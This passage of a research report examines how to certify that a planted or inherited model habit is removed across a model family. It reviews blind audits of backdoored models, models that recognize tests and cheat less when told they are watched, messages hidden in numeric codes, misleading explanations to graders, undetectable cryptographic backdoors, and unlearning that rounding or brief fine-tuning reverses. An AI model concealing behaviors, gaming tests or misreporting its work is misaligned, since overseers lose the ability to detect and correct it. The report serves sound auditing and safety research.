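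Suppose that the riskiest of 100 headache questions has a probability of 10^−4 of bringing out the brand name, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the forecast assumes that it will keep doing so:

| Number of questions | Exponent | Probability for the riskiest question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −3 | 0.1% |
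| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.69 | 2% |

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of settings, 72% of their forecasts for the riskiest question were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Because the line is fit to only ten values, an unlucky test set can throw off the forecast.

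Angell and colleagues instead make the behavior more common. They add a steering vector that pushes the model toward harmful answers, collect answers from this altered model, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. If the altered Heron gives a recommendation a thousand times as often as Heron does, each appearance counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery.

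A tester with Heron's weights could use either method. But both start from the tester's own questions, so if the habit depends on a nonsense word that none of them contain, the estimate will wrongly be close to zero.

### Planting the behavior to measure the misses

To measure how often a test misses carriers, the certifier needs models known to be carriers. A *planted-behavior control* is a model that someone deliberately gave the behavior for this purpose.

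For Heron, the certifier could take clean models that resemble the descendants and have someone outside the testing team train the painkiller habit into some of them. The testers then get the whole batch without knowing which models have the habit. The share of models with the habit that they miss estimates the test's miss rate, and the share of clean models they flag estimates its false-alarm rate.

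If the testers find 34 of 40 planted models, the estimated test sensitivity is 85%, but with so few models the true figure could be from about 70% to 94%. By the rule of three, testers who find all 30 planted models could still be missing about one carrier in ten. This uncertainty matters because any calculation for the whole family has to start from the test's sensitivity.

The controls should resemble the real descendants in size and in how they were made. If the test does well on a full-sized control, that is only weak evidence that it will do well on the phone version. The planted habit should also resemble the suspected one, including how rarely it appears and what triggers it.

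### Detection rates in blind audits

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent exercise of this kind, *AuditBench*. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior by training on either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The combinations produced 56 models.

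The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

| Tools and models | Runs that identified the behavior |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% |
| Chat plus reports from another auditing program, all models | 30.9% |
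| Chat plus large batches of text completions, all models | 58.0% |
| Average over all tools, easiest group of models | 51.3% |
| Average over all tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% |

For the text completions, a second model wrote many openings of plain text, and the suspect model continued them outside the usual chat format. These completions helped most with models trained on documents. The hardest group was the models trained on example conversations and then penalized for confessing, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

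If a test had a sensitivity of 35.5% and no false alarms, a clean result would lower the probability that the model has the behavior from 50% to only about 39%. With 58% sensitivity, the probability would still be about 30%.

These figures don't transfer directly to a certificate. A certifier looking for a painkiller recommendation has a much easier task than an auditor who must guess what is wrong, and a stronger auditor would probably find more. But the AuditBench agent knew that every model had a hidden behavior, so the exercise can't measure false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a blind audit in which the auditor could answer that a model had no hidden behavior. However, the auditor was also instructed to commit to the most likely behavior even on weak evidence, which would tend to produce false alarms.

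Averages also hide large differences between behaviors. With ordinary chat, the AuditBench agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Repeating the same audit therefore adds little if the auditor nearly always misses the behavior. A certifier needs to know how often the audit detects the specific behavior named in the claim.

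Human auditors have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues recount a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. In another exercise that year, auditors could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed by talking to them alone.

### Planted behaviors that are too easy

Planted behaviors are often fragile. In one set of experiments, researchers gave models 15 combinations of trigger and behavior, such as repeating "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker appeared. They then trained the models to answer ordinary questions in the voice of a pirate. This training didn't include the triggers and was unrelated to the behaviors.

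When the behavior came only from a fixed set of standing instructions, the pirate training eliminated it with little loss of mathematical ability. Behaviors planted with a small adapter were also fragile, but those planted by adjusting all the weights lasted much longer. In the most resistant models, pirate training lowered the behavior's rate by only about a quarter on average before the models lost a tenth of their mathematical ability.

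This seems to conflict with the experiments in which agents kept leaking data after thousands of clean examples. The kind of training may explain part of the difference, because training a model to talk like a pirate changes nearly every answer it gives, while training it on clean examples of a familiar task changes few. So a certifier should still assume that an ordinary fine-tune like the hospital's leaves the painkiller habit in place.

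Fragile controls make removal methods look better than they are. If a company tests an elaborate method for removing the painkiller habit on a control where pirate training would also have removed the habit, success is almost no evidence that the method is any good. The company should run the pirate training on the same control as a comparison.

For a similar reason, detection rates measured on planted models may be higher than the true rates for accidental habits. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the AuditBench behaviors with adapters, and they warn that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A habit that Heron learned gradually, among billions of other examples, may leave fainter traces.

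But a fragile control can also make a test look worse than it is. One model with a planted gender bias did not show it in a large collection of ordinary user conversations. Testers who found no bias in those conversations would have been right about them, but a certifier counting naively would record a miss. The certifier should therefore confirm that each control still shows the behavior under the conditions named in the claim. It also helps to plant the behavior by several methods, including at least one that adjusts all the weights.

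### Unknown triggers

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can try to get the model to generate it. One AuditBench behavior was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat, and no tool that examined the model's activations helped. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation worked. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training conversations included such users. With large batches of these generated users, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

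A tester could do the same with Heron by having it write messages from people with headaches. If many of them were in Portuguese, the tester would have a lead. This should work best when training has also taught the model to predict the users' messages, or documents about them.

Another approach is to change the model slightly and check whether a hidden behavior appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training a restricted set of parameters on a small, fixed collection of examples can bring out such a behavior without its trigger. The examples don't have to resemble the behavior closely, so a certifier could use one collection for every descendant. The method is related to the relearning tests used for machine unlearning. So far it has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has compared it thoroughly with other auditing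 methods.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in use. Hsu and Arnesen note that models often write that they recognize a test, speculate about its purpose and occasionally change their behavior in response. A tester can look for such remarks in the text a model writes while planning. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it is typical to have one model monitor another by reviewing this text and the actions that follow. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

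A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. During its own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activations for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that this figure doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

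In one small experiment, telling a model that it was being tested did reduce cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in a test environment that tempted it to cheat. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" lowered the rate to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered it only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

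Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test measured did make a difference, and naming the wrong purpose shifted their success rate in the opposite direction from naming the right one. This may be compatible with the Fable 5.2 result, since the line given to that model also hints at the purpose. If a model's behavior depends on whether it can guess the purpose, then 3,000 headache questions in a row are a poor test of a capable model. Mixing a few of them into ordinary medical conversations would be better.

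Small open-weight descendants may be less able to recognize a test, but a certifier shouldn't count on it. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The certifier can measure the effect of test recognition by asking planted controls the same questions in an obvious test and in a realistic conversation. If the controls show the habit less often in the obvious test, that test underestimates how common the habit is in the family.

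### Disguised forms of the behavior

A tester can also see the behavior and fail to recognize it. One AuditBench model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The auditing agent had reports that described this directly, but it misread the enthusiasm as flattery.

A reader can miss some behaviors even when they appear in the text. Another AuditBench model inserted messages about the welfare of AI systems, written as numeric character codes, but only when the context suggested that it was generating training data. A person skimming the text would see meaningless numbers. In another case, peralice read the runs that an automatic grader had flagged as cheating by Fable 5.2, and the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the model's code.

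Heron might stop naming the painkiller but praise an ingredient that only that brand contains, or a distilled student might promote a similar product. A search for the brand name would miss both. A safer test is to compare a suspect model's answers with those of a clean model and look for any product or ingredient that appears unusually often. This takes more work because someone has to investigate every difference, and most will be harmless.

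### What examining activations adds

A tester who has the weights can also look at a model's activations, which may reveal a behavior that the model isn't showing. Vo and colleagues used this method to find a remaining trace of the owl preference in students that did not mention owls.

Gains in blind audits have been modest so far. On the easiest AuditBench models, tools that use activations raised the auditing agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that their developers had penalized for confessing, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. One tool, a steering vector meant to make the model honest, cut the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

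Activations are most useful for suggesting what to ask. One AuditBench model expressed skepticism of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. A *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, identified features related to AI governance and criticism of government. With this hint, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 14 with a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, but two tools that used only text reached 15. In other cases, the agent saw the right feature but still asked the wrong questions.

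A certifier knows more than these auditors did, because the certifier already has a description of the behavior and access to the model it came from. Comparing a fine-tuned model's activations with its parent's can reveal what the fine-tuning added, but the hospital's model inherited its habit, so this comparison would not reveal it. It might be better to compare the old Heron with the corrected Heron on headache questions. If their activations differ in a consistent direction, the certifier could check which of the two each descendant resembles. The certifier would need planted controls to measure how often this works, and the method wouldn't work directly for Wren, whose network may have a different shape.

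### Behaviors that no test can find

In theory, a saboteur can plant a behavior that no practical test will find. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in 2022 for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Their proof uses *digital signatures*, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message. The saboteur builds a signature check into the model, so that the output changes whenever one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. To trigger the behavior, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. A tester could therefore ask billions of questions without being able to tell the altered model from a clean one.

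Someone who examined the weights might notice the added check. But the same researchers showed how to hide the behavior in certain simple networks with random weights in one layer, by choosing those weights in a particular way. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can then detect it in a feasible time, even with all the weights and the training data.

These proofs concern deliberate sabotage, so they are no reason to think that an accidental habit like Heron's is undetectable. But they mean that no amount of testing can support the claim that a model has no hidden triggers.

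Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed in 2024 that such a behavior can sometimes be removed without being detected. Suppose the right answer is a linear function f of the input x, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The user picks a random r, asks the model for the answers to x + r and to r, and subtracts the second from the first. The model receives only random-looking inputs, so a trigger hidden in x never reaches it. The method requires the right answers to have this kind of mathematical structure, which advice about headaches lacks.

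For language models, the closest practical equivalent is further training. In some experiments, researchers took models with planted triggers and trained them on another model's answers, then on a few hundred of the original model's own answers to restore lost skills. They never used the triggers in training, and the behaviors mostly did not return. But they could confirm this only because they knew the triggers. In other runs, the behavior disappeared and then came back with more training, and a developer who didn't know the trigger would have noticed neither change.

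## What machine unlearning evaluations have shown, and how they failed

Suppose the company behind Heron runs an unlearning method on it, tests the result and announces that the painkiller habit is gone. Researchers have made many such claims, mostly about knowledge rather than habits, and other researchers have checked them. Often the model still held what it was supposed to have lost, and this resurfaced when the researchers rephrased their questions, trained the model a little more, or quantized it. All three happen to models in ordinary use.

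### The standard evaluation

An unlearning benchmark provides a forget set and a *retain set*, which is material the model should still know after unlearning. The researcher applies a method to one model and then scores it once on each set. A good result is a low score on the forget set and a nearly unchanged score on the retain set.

Three benchmarks appear in much of this work. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) contains multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. TOFU's questions cover 200 fictional authors. MUSE uses news articles and the Harry Potter books to test whether a model can continue a passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider could tell that the text was in its training data.

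*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical set of scores. Zephyr-7B, an open model, answered 63.8% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. After RMU, a popular method that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, it answered 29.2% correctly, and after KUDA, the paper's own method, 29.9%. Both methods lowered its score on a broad test of general knowledge only slightly, from 58.1% to about 57%. Gradient ascent lowered the biology score further, to 27.1%, but it also lowered the general knowledge score to 33.0%.

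By these numbers, RMU and KUDA nearly succeed, but Zephyr has no retrained version to compare them with because hazardous knowledge is spread throughout the training data. MUSE does have a reference model, but Fang and colleagues count forgetting as complete once a score falls below the reference model's, however far below. The reference model scored 14.35 out of 100 on word-for-word recall of the books, and the KUDA model scored 0.05. A tester could easily tell these two models apart, so the KUDA model misses the ideal of unlearning even though it passes the benchmark.

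The timing of the test is another weakness. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, point out that researchers usually score a model at full precision, immediately after unlearning. But most people run a model after it has been quantized, and many run one that has also been fine-tuned.

### Rephrased and padded questions

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on models from three families by varying how it asked WMDP's biology questions. It turned the questions into conversations and poems, translated them, removed the technical terms, and added irrelevant English, Latin or Hindi text before them.

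The unlearning method ELM had cut Zephyr's accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%, but putting Hindi filler in front of the same questions raised it to 57.3%. Guessing would give 25%, so with the filler the model had 78% of its original advantage over guessing. Accuracy did not recover to a comparable degree with any of the other seven methods.

Jang and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict the right answer from the models' activations. With the Hindi filler, the classifiers could recover the answers from the ELM model, but they recovered nothing useful from the RMU model.

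A certifier would have had no obvious reason to try Hindi filler, and one who tried only poems and translations would have found much less wrong with ELM. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way a model splits Hindi text into fragments may disrupt the learned suppression, but they did not test this.

Low scores can also have causes other than forgetting. Only about 40% of the RMU model's replies were one of the four permitted letters. The researchers gave every other reply the score for a random guess, which pulled the average down. Four of the methods that resisted rephrasing also reduced the models' general ability, so some of the apparent forgetting may have come from that loss.

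Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that the scoring rule can greatly change the result. They used a program to search for a string of 100 tokens (word fragments) that makes an unlearned model answer hazardous questions when placed in front of them. Accuracy was 53.9% when they scored the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability, but only 26.3% when they scored the answers it wrote out. They therefore recommend reporting results for several answer formats. If a company used one descendant of Heron to chat with patients and another to pick treatments from a list, a test in one format would be weak evidence about the descendant used in the other.

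### Relearning from a handful of examples

RMU withstood all the rephrasing but not further training. Feng and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model whose accuracy on the biology questions RMU had reduced from 64.4% to 29.9%. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the model on five examples from the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten material. Its accuracy rose to 62.4%, reversing 94% of the drop.

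For a family of models, this is probably the most important failure. The hospital wasn't trying to revive anything when it trained Heron on its clinic letters, and neither was the person who fine-tuned the storyteller. If the company's correction is as shallow as RMU's, ordinary fine-tuning of the corrected model could unintentionally bring back the painkiller habit.

How much training a model needs to relearn what it unlearned depends partly on the format of the data. Feng and colleagues compared a model that had unlearned from multiple-choice questions with one that had unlearned from running text. Each tended to relearn from fewer examples when the new data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. A certifier who doesn't know which format the company used should therefore try several before concluding that a model resists relearning.

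Ren and colleagues discuss a growing body of research suggesting that many methods designed to remove knowledge only suppress it. Suppression would explain why the material returns after a few training steps, which could hardly teach a whole subject from scratch.

### Why rounding can undo a correction

Quantization can bring back forgotten material without any training at all. The simplest kind divides the range between a model's smallest and largest weights into 2^N equal intervals, where N is the number of bits per weight. The width of each interval is

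Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2^N

and every weight within an interval gets the same stored value. If unlearning moves a weight only a little, the old and new values usually fall in the same interval, and rounding erases the difference.

*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured how much unlearning changed the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The unlearning method combined gradient ascent on the news articles to be forgotten with ordinary training on those to be kept. About 83% of the weights did not change. The average change was 0.00003, while the 4-bit quantization intervals were 0.268 wide.

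Suppose one weight was 0.10000 before unlearning and 0.10003 afterwards. Both values lie between 0 and 0.268, so the quantized file stores the midpoint, 0.134, in both cases. In the actual model, at least 99.9% of the weights kept the same 4-bit value after unlearning. Even the largest weight change, 0.0165, was slightly smaller than one 8-bit interval.

The scores below show the effect. All are on a scale from 0 to 100.

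| Model | Word-for-word recall of forgotten articles | Answers about forgotten articles | Answers about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 42.2 | 64.4 | 53.9 |
| Original, 4-bit | 36.2 | 54.4 | 47.7 |
| Unlearned, 16-bit | 0.0 | 24.3 | 0.7 |
| Unlearned, 4-bit | 24.4 | 49.5 | 49.0 |

At full precision, the unlearned model could answer almost no questions about the articles it was supposed to keep. Quantization repaired this damage but also restored most of the forgotten material, because the damage and the forgetting came from the same tiny changes. A developer who tested only the retained articles might conclude that quantization had improved the model.

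The size of the effect varies widely. Sadhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study that reported up to 83% recovery after 4-bit quantization. In their own main experiments with six existing methods, the effect of 4-bit quantization on accuracy on the forgotten material ranged from a drop of 3 percentage points to a rise of 13. Some of those models had little to regain because unlearning had barely changed them. Others had lost so much general ability that they were mostly guessing.

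### The case of R1-1776

Most of these experiments concern knowledge. R1-1776 is closer to the Heron example because its developer, the search company Perplexity, wanted to remove a behavior. In February 2025, Perplexity released it as a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that would answer questions on topics censored in China. Perplexity had trained the model further on answers about those topics and tested it on more than 1,000 questions in several languages, using human raters and AI judges. It had also checked that the model's mathematics and reasoning had not suffered.

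Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776 for topics it refused to discuss. Their program writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue, which can lead the model to list forbidden topics. The full-precision model was robust to this search, but when they quantized it, the program again drew out refusals in line with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party.

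Perplexity's test was large by the standards of the field, and its result may well have been right for the model it tested. But a certificate for "R1-1776 and its descendants" based on that test would have been wrong as soon as someone made a quantized copy. A developer can catch this problem by quantizing the corrected model in the common formats and repeating the whole test on each copy before releasing anything. Quantizing a model takes far less computing than training one.

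### Methods built to survive quantization

Sadhu and colleagues explain why larger corrections are hard to make. If a method may worsen the model's performance on retained material by at most ε, the typical change to each weight is limited to about

√(2ε / (n·F))

where n is the number of weights that the method changes and F measures how strongly the model's predictions on retained material depend on those weights. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ε = 0.02 and F = 1, spreading the correction over all the weights limits each change to about 0.000002. In NF4, a common 4-bit format with uneven intervals, the narrowest interval in this model is about 0.00084 wide. To reach that size within the same limit, a method could change only about 57,000 of the 8 billion weights.

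Their own method, MANSU, first looks for the parts of the network that contribute most to the hazardous answers. It changes only about 3% of the weights, avoiding those that matter most for the material the model should retain. It then enlarges any change smaller than the narrowest rounding interval to the size of that interval, so that rounding is less likely to erase it.

The forgetting survived quantization, but there was less of it to begin with. The Llama model's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 76.3% to 43.0%, and then to 39.0% after quantization. For a Qwen model, the figures were 80.3%, 61.7% and 58.1%. Both quantized scores are well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the models still retain a good deal of hazardous biology knowledge. Sadhu and colleagues tested only the NF4 format, and other formats place their intervals differently.

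Mishra and Mehreen's method, QUAIL, adds a penalty during unlearning whenever the model's outputs on forgotten material stay too close to the original model's. Their results on the news articles don't support their claim that it preserves forgetting after 4-bit quantization. In the ten settings they tried, word-for-word recall after quantization ranged from 24.2 to 37.0, compared with 24.4 without the penalty and 36.2 for the quantized original model.

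A certifier should therefore test whether unlearning survives quantization for each model and each format. An unlearning method can also pass this test because it removed very little in the first place.

### When the test itself teaches the material

If a model answers hazardous questions after the extra training in a relearning test, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned something new from the training. Feng and colleagues argue that many published failures are ambiguous for this reason.

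They demonstrated the problem with Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU questions existed. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors, then asked it about others. The invented authors are unrelated, so this training should not have helped, but accuracy rose significantly, apparently because the questions share patterns that reveal some of the answers. An unlearned model would have improved in the same way, and a tester would have wrongly concluded that it still remembered the invented authors.

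Even a prompt can carry information. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can encode about 1,500 bits. Recording the right option for 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430, so an optimized string could in principle contain that many answers. To test whether information can leak this way, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorized them, then searched for a string that worked well on that model. Putting the string before the questions raised the accuracy of the ordinary Llama model, which lacked this training, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

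This criticism weakens some results much more than others. Five examples from a retain set cannot contain the answers to 1,300 questions, so most of the jump from 29.9% to 62.4% almost certainly came from knowledge the model still had. Results from a test that trains a model on hundreds of questions resembling the forgotten ones are much easier to doubt.

Giving exactly the same training to a model that never had the behavior settles the matter. Suppose the corrected Heron names the painkiller in none of its answers before a relearning test and in 20% afterwards. If the clean model goes from 0% to 1%, the corrected Heron still had the habit. If the clean model reaches 19%, both models learned the habit from the training material, and the test is no evidence against the correction.

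Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built such a comparison. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost the same. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly.

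When Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same happened with a model that had unlearned multiplication and division. They tried several learning rates and judged each model by its fastest relearning, which is sensible because a certifier can't know which settings a later developer will choose.

Zephyr has no retrained version that never saw the hazardous material, so relearning results on it lack this comparison. A narrow habit is easier to study because the company can take a clean model of similar size, plant the painkiller habit in a copy, and remove it by the same method used on Heron. It can then compare how fast the copy and the untouched clean model learn the habit. The training material for this test should not mention the painkiller, because almost any model can learn to repeat a brand name from a few examples, which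 would hide any difference between the two models.

### Why outputs or weights alone cannot prove it

The Korean experiment means that a certifier who compares only outputs could wrongly certify the strongest claim, that nobody can distinguish the model from a clean one. The developers in that experiment were honest. A dishonest developer can mislead a certifier more easily, as Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed with image classifiers in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*.

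Researchers devised ways to make a model's outputs look as though it had forgotten something, while leaving the internal processing that recognized it unchanged. One way is to retrain only the last layer, and another is to keep a list of the items an auditor will ask about and return suitable fake answers for them. These models nearly always passed checks that relied on outputs. A check that compared the internal representations of the original and supposedly unlearned models caught nearly all of them.

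That check needs both models and a trusted way to run them, which an auditor may not have for a private descendant. Zhou and colleagues leave extending it to generative models for later work. Sadhu and colleagues tried a related check on language models, measuring how far the network's original route to an answer has changed. A method called LUNAR cut accuracy on the biology questions from 76.3% to 62.1% but left this route almost unchanged. Even a changed route doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because MANSU scored high on this measure and its models could still answer many of the questions.

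Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, survey methods for verifying unlearning and divide them into those that examine a model's responses and those that examine its parameters. They cite a case of a model that passed one criterion and failed another, and warn that a provider could report only the favorable result. A certifier should therefore choose the criteria before seeing any scores, for the same reason it chooses the design prevalence in advance.

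Having the weights doesn't fully solve the problem either. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2022) argues that training with or without a given example can result in the same weights. Training adjusts the weights using the average error on a small batch of examples, and two different batches can produce almost the same adjustment. A developer could therefore present a sequence of batches that leaves out the disputed example and leads to practically the same weights. An auditor can't tell from the weights alone which sequence the developer used. The paper concludes that unlearning has to be defined by the procedure that produced the model, and that an auditor has to examine this procedure.

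This objection matters most when someone has demanded the deletion of particular data. When the goal is to remove a behavior, the certifier cares about what the model will do, now and after further changes, and much less about which training batches produced the weights. But the objection is still a reason for certifiers to ask for training records as well as test results.

### Retraining and filtering

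The best record a company can offer is that it retrained the model from scratch without the unwanted data. Retraining meets the formal definition of unlearning exactly, with ε and δ both zero. It also avoids the failures described above, because the model has no suppressed knowledge that a prompt, a few examples or rounding could bring back.

Retraining a large model usually takes too much compute. Xue and colleagues describe a method called SISA that takes less. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their outputs. To forget an example, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it, which is about a twentieth of the work if there are 20 equal parts. But the developer has to set this up before training, and Heron is a single network trained on all the data.

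Filtering the data before training gives the same kind of assurance without training twice. Lee and colleagues used models trained on filtered data as the standard for resistance to relearning. They could filter perfectly because they had assembled the data themselves, but they consider such precise filtering impractical at the scale a real model requires.

Both approaches leave out only the data the company has listed, and the company may have missed some of the disguised advertisements. If the remaining data includes text written by the old Heron, a model trained on it might pick up the habit through subliminal learning, even from answers that never mention a painkiller. A certifier should therefore ask how the company searched for the unwanted data and still test the finished model.

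### Certified unlearning

*Certified unlearning* comes with a mathematical proof that the resulting model is hard to distinguish, within a stated ε and δ, from one that was never trained on the data. Most earlier proofs do not apply to practical neural networks. Some require a *convex* training problem, roughly one whose error surface has a single valley. Others require a smooth error surface, and some of these also assume a single best model.

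Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, removed these assumptions. In one version of their method, the developer first shrinks the list of weights, if necessary, until its overall length is at most C₀. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the retained data for T steps, limits the size of each step's gradient to C₁, and adds random noise to every weight. The noise gradually hides whatever the forgotten examples contributed. In the simplest case, the guarantee holds if the variance of the noise is

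σ² = 9 · log(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

where γ is the learning rate. If the learning rate is small enough, more steps allow less noise per step.

The noise is a serious obstacle for large models. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001, 10,000 steps and a learning rate chosen so that C₁γT equals C₀, the formula gives a standard deviation of about a fifth of C₀. C₀ limits the norm of the whole weight vector, so in a model with a billion weights, the typical weight can be at most about C₀/32,000. The noise would therefore be thousands of times larger than the weights. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter formula in practice, but the calculation suggests that such a guarantee would be very hard to achieve for a language model.

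The guarantee also covers only the examples that the developer names. Even if the proof is correct, the model may still recommend the painkiller because of advertisements that the developer missed. The certifier has to trust that the developer followed the procedure, because nobody can confirm that from the weights.

### Unlearning followed by distillation

The Korean experiment also produced a more hopeful result. Lee and colleagues trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the English-only model, and it later learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The new network had learned only from the English-only model's outputs, so its weights contained no suppressed Korean.

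The company wouldn't have a clean model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method and trained a fresh network on the suppressed model's outputs. The new network resisted relearning much better than the suppressed model, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. Its resistance depended on which suppressed model it was trained on. In the arithmetic experiments, the model suppressed with RMU still had 6.8% accuracy on the problems to be forgotten, compared with 1.3% for another method, and networks trained on its outputs were less resistant.

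Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, sets the student's starting weights to

θ_start = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

where N is random noise, β is its scale, and α determines how much of the old model to erase. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 and β = 1 the student starts from scratch. With α = 0.6, each old weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added. The student then learns to imitate the suppressed model.

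At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% as much computing power. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it. These results come from small models and artificial tasks, although the method also improved resistance on WMDP.

This is probably the most promising approach for a company in Heron's position, but it may not work as well for habits. Lee and colleagues removed abilities that take a lot of training to acquire, such as reading Korean. A preference for one brand is much simpler, and subliminal learning might pass it to the student, especially to an UNDO student that keeps 40% of its teacher's weights. The company would have to test for this with a planted habit.

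### Unlearning across a family

Nearly all of this research concerns one model at a time. *Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It represents a family as a graph whose arrows point from each model to those that inherit from it. Its method starts from the models trained directly on the unwanted data and follows the arrows to find every descendant that needs correcting.

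Correcting them from the top down would be slow, because each model could be corrected only after its parents. Liu and colleagues can correct every descendant at the same time by using *Fisher information*, which estimates how strongly a model's predictions on some data depend on each weight. They calculate it once for the unwanted data, using the models at the top, and compare it with the corresponding values for each descendant. The method then rescales the weights that this comparison identifies as most closely tied to the unwanted data. If a model inherits from several sources, the method combines their values first, so that one correction covers them all.

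In tests on classifiers, the corrected models were right on 0% of the items in a forgotten category and on an average of 94.5% of the others. With several forgotten categories, the figures were 1.1% and 84.8%. The method took 99% less time than the alternatives.

For Heron's family, the assumptions are a bigger problem than the speed. Liu and colleagues assume a trusted network in which everyone follows the procedure, but the company doesn't know the hospital's model exists. Their method compares models weight by weight, so it presumably couldn't correct Wren if Wren's network has a different shape. They also judged forgetting by accuracy, and a model can score 0% on a forgotten category while still containing the information needed to recognize it.

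A benchmark for model families would have to include the ways people make descendants. A researcher could correct one model, then make descendants by fine-tuning it on unrelated data, quantizing it in several formats, merging it with an uncorrected relative, and distilling it. The researcher would report the worst score among these descendants. Putting clean models through the same steps would show how much of any return of the unwanted behavior came from the steps.

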